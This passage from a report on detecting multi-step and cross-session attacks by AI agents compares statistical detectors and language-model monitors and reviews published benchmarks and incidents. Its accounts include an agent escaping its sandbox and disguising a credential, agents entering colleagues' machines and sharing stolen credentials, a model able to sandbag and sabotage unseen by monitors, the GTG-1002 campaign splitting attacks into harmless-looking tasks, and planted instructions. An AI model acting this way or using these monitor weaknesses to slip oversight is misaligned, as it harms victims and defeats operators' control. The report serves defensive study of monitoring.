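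Such a model is hard to build. With seven stages and 50 kinds of event, it has 385 separate probabilities to estimate for movements between stages and for events alone. Somebody also has to label the stages in recorded attacks, or training will produce groupings that may not match the stages an analyst would recognise. The model also accounts for only part of the dependence between events. It assumes that events are independent once the stage is known, so seven automatic retries would still push the estimate towards probing.

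### A classifier borrowed from fraud detection

Banks face a similar problem with card payments, since a pattern of purchases may look abnormal even when each purchase looks normal. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu and Guo, 2026) applies the banks' approach to agents. It describes the session so far with 42 numbers and uses XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to learn which combinations are dangerous, instead of setting a ratio for each event by hand.

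Some of the numbers describe the current prompt, tool and context, and others count refusals and retries in the session. Eleven describe how the session has developed, such as whether the tools used keep getting riskier, what share of the last three turns used a high-risk tool, whether an email recipient is new, and how many turns separate the first read of sensitive data from a later external message. The detector recalculates them before each action.

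Yu and Guo tested four kinds of attack:

| Pattern | Turns | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Split exfiltration | 2 | The agent reads a sensitive file, then emails an outside recipient |
| Context laundering | 4 | Harmless web requests come before a sensitive read and an outside message |
| Privilege drift | 4 | The agent moves step by step from low-risk to high-risk tools |
| Staged burst | 3 | Several sensitive reads follow one another, then a single message goes out |

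Yu and Guo used only synthetic data, generating 12,000 interactions from templates. The test set contained 1,200 harmless and 1,200 harmful interactions. They scored each interaction after every turn, which gave them around 6,000 partial sessions to classify. In the next table, "blocked" means the share of attacks that never reached the harmful action.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attacks blocked | Time per check |
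|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language-model reading of the current turn | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 43 ms |
| The same for the last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% | 43 ms |
| XGBoost on 42 numbers | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The detector can block 92% of attacks with a recall of only 0.66 because recall counts partial sessions, while the blocking rate counts whole attacks. Every partial session from an attack is labelled harmful, including the first turn, when the agent may only have fetched a web page. No detector can recognise all of these early partial sessions, but to block an attack it only has to recognise one partial session before the harmful action.

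Yu and Guo don't report false positive rates, but we can estimate them roughly from precision and recall. If harmless and harmful partial sessions were equally common in the test, XGBoost flagged about 7% of the harmless ones and the three-turn detector about 0.6%. XGBoost therefore blocked more attacks partly because it raised many more alarms. It also ranked sessions somewhat better (an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.94), so it would probably keep some advantage if both detectors had the same false positive rate, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. A rate of 7% per check would be far too high for most uses, since a session with dozens of harmless actions would very likely set off a false alarm.

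The paper doesn't give the delay in turns either. One check takes 4.6 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run before every action, but this figure doesn't measure how far an attack had got when the detector recognised it.

Yu and Guo's tests removing groups of numbers from the detector offer mixed support for the idea that a session's development matters most. A detector using only the eleven numbers that track development blocked 87% of attacks. Removing those numbers from the full detector cut the share blocked from 94% to 76%, the largest drop for any group. (The full detector scores slightly differently in these tests than in the main comparison.) But F1, which combines precision and recall, fell further without the counts of refusals, retries and similar behaviour, from 0.81 to 0.65, compared with 0.68 without the eleven numbers. Both groups depend on the session's history, so the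 case for a detector that remembers earlier steps is fairly strong, at least in these data.

The bigger doubt is that the training and test attacks came from the same four templates. Three of these end with a sensitive read and an outside message, and the detector measures the gap between those two steps. The results show that XGBoost can learn attack patterns somebody has described, but not how well it would detect an agent that finds a new one.

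Recorded sessions of a real agent suggest that the task is harder outside a simulation. In the collection by King and colleagues, the median harmful session matched the median harmless one on each of the most informative system-call measures, and the two groups differed in the most extreme tenth of values. A detector that relies on such totals can recognise an unusually busy attack but has little information to identify one that is about as busy as ordinary work.

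### Slow attacks and resetting the score

Many older detectors count events within a fixed period, as in Snort's rule about five addresses within 60 seconds, so anyone who scans more slowly stays below the threshold. The threshold random walk instead adds up evidence for as long as it keeps a record, so the speed of the scan makes no difference. Jung and colleagues note that the detector therefore has to store a record of every computer it encounters, and a flood of connections from false addresses could fill its memory. Memory is less of a problem within an agent's session, where one score and a list of important events take up little space.

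If a detector keeps all evidence, harmless refusals add up over a long session, so designers often let old evidence fade. If the score halves every hour and the road-spending agent waits four hours after its second attempt before opening the credentials file, the early score of 12 shrinks to 0.75, and the file and the login bring it to only 90. The same four events that raised an alarm when they happened within five minutes no longer raise one. Evidence also fades in a hidden Markov model, because its estimate drifts back towards ordinary work whenever nothing suspicious happens.

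The monitor should give some facts less weight as they age, but not all of them. An old refusal is weak evidence of what the agent is doing now, but a password that the agent read four hours ago still works. The monitor can record "this session holds the administrator's token" as a lasting state, as the two-state automaton does, and remove it only when someone has changed the password. It can reset the other facts when a new task starts, but it should keep the list of credentials. It shouldn't reset anything when a sub-agent starts.

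Wald's lower limit raises a related problem. The threshold random walk stops watching a computer once it has cleared it, which would be unwise for an agent that may change course later. A common variant called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum") never clears a computer or agent. It resets the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a long harmless period can't offset later evidence of an attack. But each reset gives the detector another chance to raise a false alarm. With a limit of 900, the only guarantee is that at least 900 events will pass on average before a false alarm. The sessions recorded by King and colleagues averaged about 3,500 system-call events, so a detector that scored every event could raise several false alarms per session. It would need a much higher limit, or it should score only the few informative events.

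### When normal behaviour changes

A likelihood ratio compares attacks with harmless sessions, so it becomes inaccurate when harmless sessions change. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot tested the threshold random walk on more recent traffic from two networks and found that false positives increase as machines and services come and go. If a server disappears, its regular users fail to connect and start to look like scanners.

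Agents' environments change often. A portal may move its tables, an administrator may tighten a permission, or an update may make a model more persistent. Suppose refusals were three times as common in attacks as in harmless sessions when the detector was trained. If they become three times as common in harmless sessions while attacks stay the same, the true ratio falls to 1, but the detector still multiplies by 3 for each refusal. Yu and Guo's measures of new recipients and new file paths have the same weakness because they compare each session with a profile of harmless behaviour from the training data, and nearly every path is new after a company reorganises its folders.

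Sudden changes are easier to recognise than gradual ones. When dozens of sessions receive the same refusal from the same system within minutes, a broken permission is a likely cause. The monitor can give that refusal less weight until somebody investigates, but it should keep recording the refusals, because many agents probing one system at once would look similar.

Updating the ratios automatically from recent sessions would keep up with gradual change, but it could make the detector treat an attack as normal. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory for two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the detector had been updated with that traffic labelled as harmless, it might have given the messages a ratio close to 1 by July. Someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the sessions that define normal behaviour, and the operator should test the updated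 detector on known attacks before relying on it.

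## Can a language model judge a whole session?

A language model can read a session's trace and judge whether the agent is heading towards harm, even if nobody has written a rule for that kind of attack. In recent tests, such monitors separated harmful sessions from harmless ones fairly well, but they often flagged sessions at the wrong moment. Most of the evidence about their everyday use comes from OpenAI, which has published few numbers.

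### What the monitor reads and returns

The monitor is usually an ordinary language model with its own prompt. The prompt contains the user's instructions and the trace so far, including the agent's tool calls, their results and, in some systems, the agent's written reasoning. It should also state the agent's scope. If the prompt includes the fact that the road-spending agent has only a read-only account, the monitor can recognise the agent's use of the finance administrator's login as a violation, rather than having to guess whether it was allowed.

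The wording of the question given to the monitor also matters. OpenAI distinguishes between asking whether an action is allowed and asking what outcome a sequence of actions is leading towards. Only the second question requires the monitor to connect events.

A language-model judge normally returns a score or a verdict. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had their monitors write a few sentences of reasoning and then rate suspicion from 1 to 10. Because a model may give different answers to the same question, they ran most monitors five times and averaged the scores. AgentTrust, the open-source monitor whose rules the previous section described, also has an optional language-model judge. As Yang explains, it assesses data exposure, effects on the system, risk to credentials, whether the action exceeds the task, and whether it is reversible.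 It returns a verdict in a fixed format that other software can read.

Unlike the statistical detectors, a model-based monitor can be used without first collecting recorded attacks. But a suspicion score of 8 out of 10 doesn't come with a limit on false alarms, as Wald's test does. The operator has to run the monitor on harmless sessions to find out how often it gives an 8, and do so again whenever the monitor's model or prompt changes.

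### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger reader

Sending every event to a powerful model is expensive, so many systems start with a cheaper check. AgentTrust applies its rules first and calls a language model only when they give an ambiguous result. The model can make the verdict more severe but not less. If the model is unavailable or returns an unreadable answer, AgentTrust flags the action for human review instead of letting it through.

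A small language model can also read each session first and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Suppose the small model passes on 10% of harmless sessions and 95% of harmful ones, and the stronger model then flags 5% of the harmless sessions it receives and 90% of the harmful ones. Together they flag 0.5% of all harmless sessions and 85.5% of all harmful ones. If the stronger model costs 16 times as much per session and nearly all sessions are harmless, using both costs about 2.6 times as much as using the small model alone. Using the stronger model on every session would cost 16 times as much.

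The 5% of attacks that the first reader missed never reach the stronger model, so a better one wouldn't catch them. This weakness is pronounced in AgentTrust, because actions that the rules allow outright don't reach the language-model judge. The judge would therefore never review an attack made up entirely of allowed actions. Checking a random sample of the sessions that the first reader passes would at least show the operator what it misses.

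A more expensive model isn't necessarily a much better monitor. *AutoRAS* (2026) tested four models as monitors on 100 runs of knowledge and mathematics tasks, which people had labelled for nine types of failure. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the labels 94.9% of the time at a total cost of $0.31, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4 at $4.89 and 96.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 at $0.17. These were ordinary failures, not attacks. Accuracy may also make the monitors look better than they are, because a monitor that never reported a failure would score well if most runs lack most of the nine types.

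### What a long session loses when the monitor shortens it

The most thorough method is for the monitor to reread the whole session after each new message, but the amount of text it reads then grows with the square of the session's length. For 200 messages of equal length, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 messages, about a hundred times as many as if it read each one once. Model providers can store repeated text to reduce the price, but the monitor still has to find the relevant facts in an ever longer session.

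*MCAIR* (2026) measured the tokens and time needed to judge an agent's run once, after it had finished. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, reading only the final answer took about 1,160 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) on average, and reading the whole run took about 4,960. The calls averaged between one and three seconds. Those runs were short compared with a typical Claude Code session, which Yang puts at 100,000 tokens or more. Reading a whole session of that length before every action would be slow and expensive.

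Alternatively, a monitor can read the trace in chunks and carry a summary forward. The sequential monitor in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) receives the user's request, a summary of the session so far and the next chunk. It then scores the agent's cumulative behaviour and updates the summary. It reads each message only once, but the summary may omit a detail that seems unimportant at the time. In the road-spending session, the first summary might include the agent's search of several folders for data on roads but leave out the credentials file. The administrator's login in the next chunk would then look unconnected to that search.

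AgentTrust's judge uses a different shortcut. When less than a fifth of the text has changed and all the changes are at the end, it sends the model only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict. Otherwise it sends the whole text again. This suits a session that grows steadily, but the earlier verdict influences the next one. If the model judged at 10:06 that opening the credentials file was harmless, it may not have the file's details at 10:07, when they would change the verdict.

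A third method, extract-and-evaluate, has one model pick out suspicious passages and another score them. The quotations preserve the exact wording, which a summary may not, but the second model receives only what the first one selected. Arike and colleagues, cited by Pramod and colleagues, proposed the method after finding that monitors often do better when given less information. A shorter input can therefore improve the judgement as well as save money, if it contains the relevant events. With any of these methods, it makes sense to keep refusals, credentials and changes of scope in a separate list so that summarising cannot remove them.

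Models also differ in how well they read long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with a key detail halfway through. Two monitors that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. An operator whose agents run for hours therefore has to test the monitor on sessions of that length.

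### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark that gives the most detailed comparison of sequential monitors. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from a collection that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 along with their own sequential monitors. Each harmful task consists of 3 to 13 requests that look innocent on their own. The benchmark also contains sessions in which someone plants instructions in a tool's result. The agent obeys these instructions in the harmful versions, but ignores them and completes the user's task in the harmless ones.

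The benchmark measures when a monitor first flags a session as well as whether it does. A flag counts as timely if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that achieves the goal. In one session, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the session before there was any sign of harm, and one at message 71 would be too late.

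The table shows results with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall and timely flags are both shares of harmful sessions. Each figure is the highest that a monitor reached while flagging no more than 10% of harmless sessions, so the two can come from different thresholds.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUROC | Recall | Timely flags | Planted instructions: AUROC | Recall | Timely flags |
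|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Everything so far, judging the intent of the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | None within the limit | None within the limit |
| Everything so far, judging the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracts from everything so far | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

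The second monitor was excellent on split tasks but close to chance on planted instructions, probably because the planted text also appears in the harmless sessions, where the agent ignores it. A monitor that reacts to alarming text flags both versions, and this one flagged at least 63% of harmless sessions at every threshold. When the team told a monitor with the same input to judge the agent's current action, its score rose to 0.99. Chen and colleagues' monitors, which read the user's requests and the tools' results, had the same trouble with planted instructions. Operators seldom know which kind of attack to expect, so judging the agent's actions is the better default.

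The first monitor did surprisingly well for one that saw a single message at a time, given that the guard models used by Kothamasu and colleagues had let through nearly all of the separate parts. But the parts were less well disguised in the sessions that Pramod and colleagues generated, because in many of them the agent does something plainly harmful several requests before it reaches the final goal. Even so, reading the history and judging the current action raised recall from 78% to 94%.

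The share of timely flags on split tasks was low almost entirely because the monitors flagged too early. The team inspected 21 of these early flags and found that harmful content came before 20 of them, often in preparatory steps that did no direct damage. An operator trying to prevent a theft would probably welcome some of those warnings. Counting flags up to four messages early as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors shown. The timing figures therefore reflect less badly on these monitors than they first appear to, although an early flag gives its reviewer less evidence.

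Monitors can also flag sessions in which the agent refuses to do harm. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful sessions up to the first harmful step and then had the agent decline it. With most of the models they tested, the monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these sessions. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. A security team looking for misuse might still want to know that a user had asked for something harmful, but it would have no reason to stop an agent that had already refused.

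Several features of the benchmark make real performance hard to predict. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and the simulated tool results, and language models rather than people marked where harm began on split tasks. The team also chose the thresholds using the same sessions it tested on. Choosing them on separate sessions lowered Gemma's rate of timely flags on split tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. Few operators could tolerate having 10% of their harmless sessions flagged.

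### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

OpenAI built a monitor for whole sessions after the internal model described in the first section got out of its sandbox and disguised a credential. The monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. When it finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can examine what happened and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This suits overreach and hijacking, where the user would want to stop the agent, but in a case of misuse the user could resume the attack.

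OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning tasks with the new safeguards in a small set of internal environments where the model had misbehaved. In its July 2026 post, OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that everything they missed was of low severity. It doesn't give the number of environments, the share of actions caught before or after, or the number of harmless sessions the monitor paused. The monitor must have interrupted some work needlessly, because OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

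The misses given as examples of low severity may have been more serious than that label suggests. In one, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began connecting to other running machines without a good reason. It got into some of the same user's machines, and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Neither case ended in serious damage, and OpenAI seems to have judged severity at least partly by the outcome. But a monitor should recognise an attempt to enter colleagues' machines whether or not it succeeds.

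The reruns also differed from the original sessions. OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat its earlier misconduct, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. If the model behaved well the second time, there was no misconduct for the monitor to detect. OpenAI had also given the model further alignment training, and doesn't say whether the reruns used the retrained version. A better-controlled test would feed the monitor the recorded traces of the original sessions, event by event, and record when it first raised an alert. This would measure detection on the original evidence, but it could not show how the agent would respond to being paused.

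OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the following weeks. This is mildly reassuring, but the report relies partly on the monitor being tested, so it might omit circumventions that the monitor missed.

### Auto-review of individual requests

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026 for its coding agent Codex, covers only Codex's requests for permission to act outside its sandbox. It sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect, and approves or denies the request with a reason.

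*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) traces 10,000 actions in an illustration based on internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approved every request.

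The high approval rate means that auto-review rarely gets in the agent's way, but it does not measure whether the approvals were right, so Trębacz and colleagues tested that on artificial cases. The reviewer, a GPT-5.4 model set to reason only briefly, denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached. It also denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the planted-instruction test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the denial rate fell to 90.2%, which the team attributes mainly to cases that were not serious enough to block. In a harder test on whole trajectories, the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of them.

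Auto-review also uses repeated denials, which earlier sections described as a useful warning. A single denial followed by another attempt is weak evidence, because OpenAI instructs the agent to look for a safer method after a denial. Several denials in a row are harder to explain, so auto-review stops the session when they occur. Monitors can be misled, and testers found that auto-review approved some commands it should not have.

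OpenAI also tried auto-review on transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion, and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. If so, every session would have produced at least one flag, which is enough to bring in a person. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it used or how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged.

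The result also assumes that the dangerous actions would have reached the reviewer. Auto-review does not check actions that the sandbox already permits, which in July included access to Artifactory. The test supports the claim that the reviewer can recognise dangerous actions it receives, but whether it would have received the first steps depends on what the operator allows within the sandbox.

### Judging actions alone, or actions and reasoning

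Written reasoning can reveal the purpose of an ambiguous action. For example, a trace may show that an agent opened a credentials file, while its reasoning shows that it was looking for a way round a refusal. Reasoning can also give an earlier warning, since an agent may write down a plan before carrying it out. However, a monitor that reads only actions can still judge an agent whose written reasoning isn't useful.

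OpenAI compared three kinds of monitor when it tested GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. Some monitors read only the model's reasoning, some read only its actions and their results, and full-context monitors read both. OpenAI uses full-context monitors for Astra in practice. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the test definitions, reports that reasoning-only monitors did markedly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while action-only monitors did better.

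OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's monitorability, the ease with which a monitor can detect its misbehaviour, has decreased. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security restrictions.

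That defence is reasonable for the sabotage results, but the decline also appears in OpenAI's standard tests, where nobody told the model to hide anything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's published account of its safety testing, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for Sol at most output lengths. Giving a monitor the actions as well as the reasoning therefore doesn't fully make up for what the reasoning no longer reveals. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted in the commentary, says that monitors reading both still work reliably in practice. Both claims can be true if detection has fallen from a very high level, but OpenAI's overview doesn't give the detection rates needed to tell how far it has fallen.

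The change also complicates other evidence about the model. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have found less to flag in its reasoning. The overview doesn't specify how much the flags depended on reasoning, so outsiders can't separate the two explanations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not complete its own tests of how well Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent.

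A judge that can't rely on an agent's written reasoning loses important evidence of the attacks in this report, but it can still use records of the agent's actions. An agent that probes a server, takes a password and copies data leaves such records whatever it writes. An agent that deliberately does badly in a test leaves far less evidence. Written reasoning is best used as additional evidence that can raise the suspicion score. If its absence lowered the score, an agent that wrote little would look safer than one that explained itself.

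OpenAI has nevertheless extended monitoring of both reasoning and actions to every use of Astra that involves tools. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitoring system for customers is based on the internal one, which can page staff who can stop a workload. OpenAI says the monitoring takes significant computing power but gives no figure. The system for its research work is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, which is much slower than auto-review, which checks actions before they run. In July, agents passed Hugging Face's production credentials to one another in under 30 minutes.

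## How is an attack found when it is spread over several sessions or agents?

A monitor has to keep some information from each session and compare it with what happens later to find an attack spread over several sessions. If it starts afresh every time, it may see only parts that look harmless. Deciding what to keep is hard. Storing everything is expensive and intrusive, and in an April 2026 test, a model that read every message found fewer attacks than one that read a selection.

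### What continues after a session ends

A session is a convenient unit for a defender to monitor because it has a beginning, an end and a single trace. But an attacker can divide the work among several accounts, run many agents at once or come back the next day, and a monitor that reads each session separately will miss the connections. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents in separate sessions cooperated through a message board. Sub-agents belong to the session that started them, but a monitor that reads each sub-agent's trace separately will also miss the connections between them.

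An agent usually starts a new session with an empty context, so something else has to carry the attack forward. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) lists several possibilities, including an agent's long-term memory, a database entry and a file in shared storage. In one example, a secret setting enters the system in one session, an agent summarises it for a weekly digest in a second, and the digest is sent out in a status update in a third. Nothing marks the digest as coming from a secret. A rule against sending data after reading a secret would allow the last step unless the "secret read" mark followed the data into later sessions.

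Stored memory can also carry instructions. If a hijacked agent saves a planted instruction as a note, the agent may read it in a later session as one of its own records, when the web page it came from is no longer visible. In one of Azarafrooz's test cases, an early session includes a request to file a document, and a later one includes a request to share a file of credentials that cites an invented memo as permission. A monitor is more likely to recognise this if every stored note includes its original session and source.

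Some attacks leave nothing behind in the agent's systems. An attacker might ask hundreds of innocent questions over several weeks and assemble the answers into a list of a company's staff and internal addresses. Only the attacker's notes connect the sessions, so the defender needs a record of the questions.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign divided among many agents and sessions. The group behind it, GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its operators built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing credentials and extracting data, and gave them to Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators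 also claimed to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests.

The framework tracked each attack and combined results from many sessions. Claude wrote files listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of the attack, so the operators could resume after an interruption or hand the attack over to someone else. The operators therefore had a much fuller record of the campaign than a monitor limited to one session would have.

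Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of activity but doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. The estimate also seems to leave out building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls this the hardest part and says that people had to do it. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

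Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection. This suggests that accumulated activity exposed the group, but Anthropic doesn't identify the detector or say how long the campaign had been running. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published this as thousands per second and corrected it a day later.) That pace shows that a program was sending the requests, but a team of harmless coding agents could produce it too.

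Anthropic also stopped the campaign gradually. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Ending a single session would have achieved little, because the operators could have continued from another account using the files they had already saved.

Outsiders questioned how much the account proved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that other defenders can look for in their logs. He also considered the techniques ordinary and already detectable. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how the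 agents had worked together or how often people had to step in. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

Tentler's objection is the weakest of these. Splitting up the task plausibly explains why Claude cooperated, since the same technique worked on the agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested. Beaumont and Easterly have a better case, because without the prompts or the signal that led to detection, other providers can't check the estimate of autonomy or test whether their own monitors would have found the campaign. They may well need to know, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of operating has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

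### A test of memory between sessions

Azarafrooz's study compares three ways of giving a monitor the history it needs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The first judges each session alone, the second reads the users' messages from all sessions at once, and the third reads a selection that a small program builds up as messages arrive.

The selection program represents each message as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. Beforehand, a language model writes examples of requests that fit the agent's rules, and the program calculates their average μ and their spread Σ. It then gives each new message x a score

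s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which increases with the message's distance from these acceptable requests. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the program stores the message with the weight s(x) − τ, so the most unusual messages rank highest. Azarafrooz set τ at the level that a tenth of the acceptable examples exceed.

The list holds up to 50 entries. If another message would exceed the limit, the program merges two similar entries, adds their weights and keeps up to five of the original texts. The judge reads only one of those texts, so the number of messages it has to read stops growing, however many sessions the agent has run.

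The synthetic test data contained 26 attacks of different types and 28 harmless cases. The attacks were spread over about 24 sessions on average, most of them harmless. Every case involved one of seven agents with a written scope, such as a customer support agent that must never share credentials. Half the harmless cases were ordinary work. The others resembled attacks, for example because a long series of routine approvals ended with one more request.

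The first version of the test was too easy, because the judge that read one session at a time flagged all 26 attacks. Azarafrooz then had a stronger model reword the flagged sessions until the judge no longer flagged them, while keeping details such as file paths and web addresses. This worked for 90 of 113 sessions. In the paper's results table, 12 attacks had no flagged sessions left, although the number is given as 14 in the text.

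| What the judge reads | Attacks found before rewording (of 26) | Attacks found after rewording (of 26) | False alarms on ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms on attack-like work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| All messages from all sessions | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Having the model read all the sessions together didn't help much, even though the longest log filled only 15% of its context window. The harmless messages seem to have diluted the evidence. In six of the reworded attacks, at least one session still looked suspicious by itself, but the model missed the attack when it read them all.

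After rewording, the selection led to the most detections, but mainly because it removed distractions. Of the 12 attacks that the single-session judge could no longer detect, six were detected using the selection and five using the full log. Most of the selection's lead came from the 14 that the single-session judge could still detect, of which 13 were detected using the selection and eight using the full log. The results therefore support remembering earlier sessions more strongly than they support this way of doing it.

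The study also hardly tested the memory limit. By the paper's count, each attack contained 22 to 40 messages, too few to fill a list of 50. An agent that has worked for months would fill it, and these results don't show whether the merging would preserve the right evidence.

The judge gave one verdict on the whole selection, which it received in order of weight rather than time, so a correct verdict may have come too late to prevent the harm. Its prompt was also written for this kind of input, which may explain some of the improvement. Azarafrooz, who works at Intrinsec AI, acknowledges that the sample is too small to separate the three methods reliably and that all the judges came from one provider. The sessions in each case were also already grouped, whereas a real monitor has to decide which of thousands of sessions belong together.

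### Whether to read requests or records

Azarafrooz argues that a monitor should concentrate on what users ask for, because later records lose information. If an attacker's goal G shapes the prompt P, which shapes the agent's actions A, which produce the log L, information theory gives

I(G; P) ≥ I(G; A) ≥ I(G; L),

where I measures how much the second item reveals about the first. No analysis of the log can recover what was lost on the way.

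This argument is reasonable for misuse, where a user brings the goal, but the inequality holds only if the goal affects the actions solely through the prompt. In overreach, the harmful plan develops during the work, as it did before the attack on Hugging Face. A memory of only users' messages would have missed most of the evidence there, so a monitor for overreach also needs to carry forward actions and results.

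A monitor that reads text from many sessions also gives an attacker a way to influence it. Messages that look harmless separately can combine into an instruction to ignore the evidence. In some of the test cases, the attacker claims in a final session that the earlier ones were an authorised drill and asks the monitor to withdraw its alert. The monitor can't verify this, because the claim arrives through the same channel as the attack. GTG-1002's operators used a similar cover story with Claude. Proof of permission should therefore come from a separate source, such as a list of approved tests that the agent and its users can't edit.

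### What to carry forward, and what it costs

The easiest facts to keep are those that take up little space and reveal little about the user's conversations. A monitor that keeps fingerprints of credentials can connect a password that an agent read on Monday with a login on Thursday, even if the two sessions used different accounts. If it keeps a list of refused targets, it can detect that several accounts are trying to reach the same unpublished table. Both records extend the linking methods described earlier, but they give little evidence of why somebody wanted access.

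A risk score can add up weak signals over many days. The score that Guru and colleagues developed at Anthropic combines an actor's activity in the Claude chat service, Claude Code and the API, so moving between products doesn't reset it. They calculated it for accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so it's unclear how well it would identify new attackers. A score tied to an account also doesn't carry over when the account's owner opens a new account.

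Accounts can point to the wrong person too. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that attributed this activity to the account's owner would have mistaken the victim for the attacker. When an account triggers an alarm, investigators should therefore check who was using it before concluding that the customer is guilty.

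A monitor that wrongly links sessions from unrelated people can raise an alarm when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose that 2% of harmless sessions contain a suspicious refusal, and that the monitor raises an alarm when it links three such sessions to one person. If the refusals are independent, the chance of a false alarm from one person's five sessions is about 1 in 13,000. If the monitor attributes 100 sessions from a shared office connection to one person, the chance rises to 32%. A shared network address is useful for narrowing a search, but it is poor evidence that two sessions belong to the same person.

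Summaries and selected messages preserve more of a session's purpose, but they take up more space. The messages in Azarafrooz's data averaged about 1,900 tokens, so keeping 50 of them would take about 95,000 tokens for each user or agent that the monitor follows. Selection is also intrusive because it deliberately keeps the messages that differ most from ordinary requests. For a customer support agent, those might include a customer's explanation of an illness or a divorce. People may also avoid asking legitimate questions if they know a provider keeps a record of their suspicious ones.

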